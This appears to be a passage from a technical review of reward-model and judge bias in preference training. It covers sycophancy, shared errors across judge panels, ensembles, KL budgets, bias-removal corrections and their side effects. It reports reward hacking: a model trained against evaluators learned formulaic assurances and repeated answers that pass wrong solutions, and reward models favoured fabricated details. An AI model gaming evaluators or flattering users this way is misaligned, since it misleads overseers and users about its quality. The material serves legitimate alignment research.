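Without pressure, all four versions scored about the same on a test of general knowledge, yet people rated the accuracy-first version lowest. After statistical adjustment, its ratings on a five-point scale were lower than those of the version without special instructions by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. A developer who chose among the four by user ratings would therefore have rejected the most reliable one.

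The ratings of the two agreeable versions didn't differ significantly from those of the version without instructions, even though the strongly agreeable one gave in to nearly every false claim. Perhaps the reward for agreement has a ceiling and the ordinary model had already reached it. A few bits can fully exploit a bias with a ceiling, as the length bonus showed.

The study can't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the ratings came from conversations about policy, which had no right answers, and the accuracy figures came from a different task. The instructions also changed warmth and tone, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain cite two earlier studies, by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers even when those answers affected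 their judgments.

### How much of the error is shared

An error that consistently goes in one direction is systematic, but its consistency doesn't show what share of the total error it makes up. Under the earlier variance formula, the correlation ρ between judges' errors is the share of one judge's error variance that is common to the whole panel. In the panel's average score, that share rises to ρ times the effective number of judges. Three recent audits give enough information to calculate both shares.

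| Panel | Effective number of judges | Common share of one judge's error | Common share of the panel average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten language-model judges | 3.5 | 21% | 72% |
| Nine language-model judges | 2.2 | 39% | 85% |
| Four reward models | 1.5 | 52–56% | 81–84% |

Hossain and colleagues audited the panel of ten, Kohli audited the panel of nine, and Afrin and Shihab audited the panel of four, with answers from two different language models.

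In two of the three panels, most of a single judge's error was specific to that judge. Once a developer averages the panel's judgments, most of the remaining error is shared. Even the errors specific to one judge act as a bias when a developer trains a policy against that one frozen judge.

In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. About half of these mistakes were of one type, in which the judges saw a contradiction where the reference label indicated none. Some of the 51 could be mistakes in the reference labels.

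Hossain and colleagues found that neither model family nor prompt style explained the errors that judges shared, although they had preregistered a prediction that errors would be more strongly correlated within a family or prompt style than across them. Family did matter in one dataset, where it raised the correlation by 0.19, but the ten judges there were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent ones.

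Afrin and Shihab's figure of 1.5 is the least certain of the three. They measured each reward model's error against another reward model outside the panel, and that model's own mistakes inflate the estimate of shared error. To see how much the choice of reference model matters, they scored the same answers with two reward models from different families. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to put the answers in opposite orders. The estimated loss from choosing with the panel was 4.0 points when measured against one reference model and 7.3 against the other.

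This much disagreement is evidence against the claim that reward models all make the same mistakes. It also means that nobody has a trustworthy estimate of shared error for the open-ended questions where developers most need reward models; the good estimates come from tasks with checkable answers.

There is even less evidence about human raters. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), even though as a group they missed many. Such agreement is at least as consistent with shared error as with accuracy.

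Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences. If they are right, and raters for the same vendor work under the same conditions, this shift would be another source of shared error. They offer predictions that others can test but report no measurements of the shift. Most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns content moderation and safety labeling, with less on ranking answers. Outsiders would have difficulty checking the hypothesis because preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day.

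### Ensembles under optimization

If reward models' errors are partly separate and partly shared, combining several models should help up to a point. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. In one kind, all five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in fine-tuning. In the other, each also had its own pretraining run.

On a Reddit summarization task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grew much larger, and scores from a bigger reward model eventually began to fall while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately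 pretrained ensembles.

The bigger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, so it could easily share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a general language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Its ratings also favored the ensembles, but they showed more decline under reinforcement learning than the bigger reward model's scores had.

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five habits that all the reward models encouraged. After training for helpfulness, roughly 50% of answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Training on the ensemble's average score produced the same habits as training on its individual members.

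Raters don't seem to have favored lists, which made up about 8% of both the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected. The reward models apparently learned to score lists highly on their own, by extrapolating in the same way to answers unlike those in their training data. With summaries, raters had slightly favored length and copying, and training exaggerated both. Shared errors can therefore come from the raters or from the models, and better raters would fix only the errors that come from raters.

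Afrin and Shihab's audits measure two benefits of an ensemble separately, a less inflated score and a better choice. With 32 candidates, going from one reward model to four cut the overstatement in the winner's score by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. But the gap in quality between the winner and the best available candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons are loose because they tested only one panel of four, and the particular models in it may matter as much as their number.

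A second audit fixed this by testing all 31 possible combinations of five reward models on math problems with known answers. The full panel picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single reward model (margin of error 0.3 to 5.8 points). At least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct on about 37% of the problems. Five other ways of using the scores, such as taking the lowest one, did not reliably pick better answers than the average. The language model that wrote the candidates was very weak and got only 3% of its answers right, so results could differ for a stronger one.

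Neither audit involved training against the panel. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did train against an evaluator. They rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model that solved about 30% of GSM8K problems, according to how likely the evaluator was to say "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. The evaluator never saw the true answers. At first, with the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90%, nearly matching training on the true answers.

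When training continued well past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model began filling its solutions with formulaic assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeating the final answer over and over. The evaluator accepted these solutions even when they were wrong.

Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with four: the model itself and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward was the average logarithm of the four probabilities of "Yes", so one low probability could reduce it considerably. If one evaluator gave "Yes" only a 1% chance, the reward could be no higher than if all four had given it 32%. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy again improved and then fell, while the reward kept rising as the model found stock phrases that most of the evaluators rated highly.

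The experiment used only four small evaluators and one set of math problems, so it can't establish how larger or more varied panels would behave. One of the four was also the model being trained. The training objective had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much divergence the stock phrases required. But the four evaluators came from four developers, the correct answers were known, and nobody had planted the error.

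## What can be added to a selection limit to control bias

A KL budget still protects against a bias that varies little across the reference policy's answers, provided the developer knows how little. Since selection can add at most σ_b√(2KL) to the average bias, keeping the increase below a tolerance t requires

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\frac{t^2}{2\sigma_b^2}$$

Suppose the developer will tolerate 0.2 points of bias. If σ_b is 0.1 points, the budget can be 2 nats, which is enough for best-of-16. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, that budget could raise average quality by up to 2 points. If σ_b is 0.5 points, the budget is only 0.08 nats, less than best-of-2 can use.

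Afrin and Shihab also give a limit for individual prompts. If the scale of the averaged error is 0.1 points, then at least 95% of the time the quality of the best-of-16 winner is within 0.72 points of the best candidate's. The limit still holds when earlier scores influence which answers the model tries next, as long as the error, given everything so far, still averages zero and has the same scale. Training tends to break this condition, because once a policy has learned that longer answers score higher, its next answers have a positive average error.

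A developer can also use a selection budget to decide when to pause training and read some answers. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, half a bit of selection made the flaw common enough to appear in a small sample, while the average error was still a tenth of what it could become. Pausing there helps only if the reader can recognize the flaw, and the cap on bias helps only if someone has measured σ_b, so both require information from outside the proxy.

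### An outside measure of quality

An exact verifier or a set of trusted labels lets a developer compare scores with something closer to true quality. Afrin and Shihab's method for two imperfect measures, introduced earlier, can also work from pairs of answers. For each prompt, draw two answers from the reference policy. Subtract the first outside measure from the proxy score of each answer, and let Δ⁽¹⁾ be the difference between the two results. Do the same with the second measure to get Δ⁽²⁾. Any constant offset cancels in these differences. With m prompts, the estimated variance of the proxy's error is

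$$\hat v=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}$$

To see what this requires, write z for the proxy's error apart from the offset, and η₁ and η₂ for the errors of the two outside measures. On average, the estimate equals

$$\mathrm{Var}(z)-\mathrm{Cov}(z,\eta_1)-\mathrm{Cov}(z,\eta_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

The last three terms vanish if each measure's errors are uncorrelated with the proxy's and with the other measure's. Otherwise, the method can fail badly. Suppose the proxy's only error is a preference for length, and the people who supply the first measure share it exactly. Then Δ⁽¹⁾ is always zero, and so is the estimate, however good the second measure is. If those people have a preference half as strong and the second measure's errors are independent, the estimate is half the true variance. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work in different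 ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model.

On grade-school math problems, they tried to turn the estimate into a guarantee, using an exact answer check and a reward model as the two measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. None of the 855 resulting limits was tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, because the guarantee assumes nothing about the differences except their range. The exact check has no errors, so it could have served as both measures here.

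Even a precise estimate gives only the variance of the error. That is enough to set a budget if the tails are light, but not enough to identify which answers the proxy overrates.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted labels to correct training directly when a developer has a few human labels and many labels from a language model. At each training step, the method computes one update from the human labels and another from the model's labels for the same examples. The difference is an estimate of the model's bias, and a weight a sets how much of it to correct. If the model's labels shift the update by B on average, the remaining bias is (1 − a)B.

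Setting a to 1 would remove the bias, but with few human labels the correction is itself noisy. Let n be the number of human labels in a step, and let S be the variance of the human-label update that the model's labels can't predict. With unlimited labels from the model, the weight that minimizes the average squared error of the update is

$$a^\star=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

For example, if S is 1 and n is 100:

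| Bias in the model's labels (B) | Share corrected (a) | Bias left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Large biases nearly disappear, while small ones mostly remain. The remaining bias is at most half of √(S/n), so halving that limit takes four times as many human labels. B and S are unknown in practice, so Frankel and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the weights during training. They report that it outperformed earlier methods of combining the two kinds of label in experiments with models as large as Llama-3.2-3B.

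Squared error at a single step is a questionable target for controlling systematic bias, though. Because training accumulates bias and averages out noise, the bias left over does more harm than the formula allows for. (If the developer reuses the same few human labels, their accidental errors recur too, which makes the comparison less one-sided.)

The human labels also define what counts as unbiased. If the language model rates long answers higher than people do, the method removes the excess but keeps people's preference for length. Removing that preference too would require trusted labels from a verifier, or from experts with enough time to check the answers.

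### Removing a direction from the reward model

Once a developer knows of a particular bias, it may be possible to remove it from the reward model without retraining. Fein and colleagues do this with the reward model's activations, the list of numbers that it computes from a prompt and answer just before producing a score. For length, they take correct solutions to math problems in a short and a long version, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, rescaled to length one, is a direction p that roughly represents length. They then replace each answer's activations h with

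$$h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

This removes the part of h that lies along p. Suppose the final step of the reward model adds 0.3 points for each unit along p, and a long answer has 4 units while a short one has 1. The correction subtracts 1.2 points from the long answer and 0.3 from the short one, which removes the 0.9-point advantage the long answer got from p. If the reward model instead subtracts points along p, the same operation adds them back, so it can correct both the older reward model that favored long answers and the newer ones that penalized them.

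The correction worked fairly well for length. When five reward models each chose among 64 answers to general prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-adjusted comparisons, the corrected model's choices beat the original's for four of the five models. The exception was the AllenAI model, whose corrected choices won 46.2% of the comparisons. On math problems, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The results for each model in *Reward Bias Substitution* show that nearly all of this gain came from the old DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

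Fein and colleagues also reduced the penalty for hedging. After the correction, all five reward models preferred a plain answer when they had ranked the answers correctly and a hedged one when they hadn't. A third correction, for the order of the answer options, clearly helped three of the five. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they set the threshold at 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the test's leaderboard.

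Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In the test where reward models chose a confidence level for an answer, full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the component left it unchanged. The right strength of removal therefore differs between reward models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

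Agreement with the user was resistant to this approach. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. This makes sense because a single direction for agreement doesn't separate the two cases. They also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and writing style.

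### The smallest penalty on agreement

Another way to handle agreement is to leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. Let m_agree be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m_correct the same average over its correcting answers. Then

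$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

Without a penalty, training multiplies the total probability of agreeing answers by m_agree and that of correcting answers by m_correct, then rescales. Subtracting λ from every agreeing answer's score divides the first multiplier by e^(λ/β). If λ is set so that the two multipliers are equal, the share of agreeing answers returns to its level under the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the one that training without the penalty would produce.

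The penalty is smaller than the bias. In the earlier example, a correction was worth one point more than agreement, raters gave agreement a two-point bonus, and training with β = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 73%. The formula gives a penalty of one point, which returns agreement to 50%. Unbiased raters would have produced a policy that agreed only 27% of the time. Matching that policy would take a two-point penalty, which a developer can't set without knowing the size of the bias.

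The required penalty also depends on how hard the developer optimizes. In the earlier case, every correction scores 1, nine-tenths of agreeing answers score 0, and the rest score 5. With β = 5, training already reduces agreement, so no penalty is needed. With β = 1, which means stronger optimization, the required penalty is 1.76 points. A penalty set during a cautious early run would therefore be too small for a more aggressive one.

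Using the formula also requires a program that detects agreement and some way of knowing that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that the line between neutrality and mild endorsement is hard to draw, and that training may exploit the detector's systematic errors. The detector is then a second proxy with its own bias. Shapira and colleagues describe the method as theoretical and didn't test it, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) with a similar penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that in one of these experiments, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates under the original reward and fell under the penalized one. The experiments didn't measure whether other unwanted features became more common.

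### What happened after a length penalty

*Reward Bias Substitution* shows why a developer should look for such changes. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times for 600 steps, always with the same KL penalty (β = 0.02).

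The researchers then tested the trained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the models also stated how confident they were in each answer.

| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
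| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The larger penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with training without a penalty, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by 4 points. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected didn't change significantly.

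A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the penalty. The KL penalty didn't prevent the loss of accuracy either.

The experiment shows that a correction can succeed on its target and still make the model worse, but it doesn't establish why. The researchers' explanation is that, with length penalized, training increased confidence instead. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedging takes words, so a length penalty further favors dropping it. This is plausible, but most of the growth in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy, and a preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain why a model would get more trivia questions wrong. The researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the model refused more questions. The size of the loss is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA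 accuracy under the larger penalty, and the experiment covers only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Why testing the reward model isn't enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, called audit data. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a test can't, in general, distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it to another feature or lowered true quality. This remains true even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the audit data.

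The proof uses a simple model in which length, confidence and quality are normally distributed features of an answer. The original reward adds all three with equal weight, and the correction removes length. Under the best policy for a KL penalty of strength β, removing length from the reward changes the average of any feature f by

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{length},f)}{\beta}$$

Suppose β is 1, and longer answers from the reference policy tend to be less confident but better, so that length has a covariance of −0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with quality. The correction then raises average confidence by 0.5 and lowers average quality by 0.5. If longer answers instead tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5 for quality and zero for confidence, the same correction raises average quality by 0.5 and leaves average confidence unchanged. The reward model, correction and audit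 data are the same in both cases. Only the reference policy differs, and the audit data don't include its covariances.

The result therefore depends on the audit data coming from somewhere other than the reference policy, as is standard for public tests of reward models. If the audit answers come from the reference policy and β is known, the developer can estimate how the policy trained on each reward would behave by weighting each answer by e^(r/β), first with the original reward and then with the corrected one. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

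Measuring true quality and every unwanted feature in the outputs of both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart, according to a companion theorem. This is nearly true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements. The paper also counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, as a side effect.

A length correction can reduce bias across prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n compares. The method published by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025) fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. In a retest on five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and score over all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On math problems, the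 accuracy of the answers chosen by the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and finds that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without side effects. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from retests in *Reward Bias Substitution* itself. Twelve reported better results from the trained or selected outputs but measured too few of the other features, and the other thirteen didn't isolate the effect on quality. This is a demanding standard, and many of these methods may work well.

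The paper recommends using the corrected reward model for best-of-n or a short training run with at least two reference policies, then reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the bias. If partial removal improves quality, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

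### Biases that nobody has listed

A developer can't remove a direction or penalize a feature without identifying the feature, because someone has to write the contrasting examples or build the detector. Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the selected outputs has the same limitation. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, such checks can establish only "no substitution within the measured panel".

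A trusted measure of quality can reveal harm without a list of traits to check. The fall in TriviaQA accuracy would have exposed the harm from the length penalty even if nobody had thought to measure confidence. But the measure has to cover the kind of task on which the harm occurs, and MMLU accuracy didn't show the harm.

The two-measure estimate also includes every error that varies between answers, even errors no one has identified. A developer could combine it with a chi-squared limit, which requires only the variance, to cap the increase in an unknown bias. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the chi-squared divergence is at most 4, selection can add no more than 0.4 points to the average error. This cap relies on outside measures that don't share the bias, which are hard to find for open-ended questions.

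Automated searches can add to the list. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes one that audited the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. It rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with those of a stronger language model. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward model's scores but lowered the stronger model's, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The search could miss biases that the two models share, and it didn't test expressed confidence.
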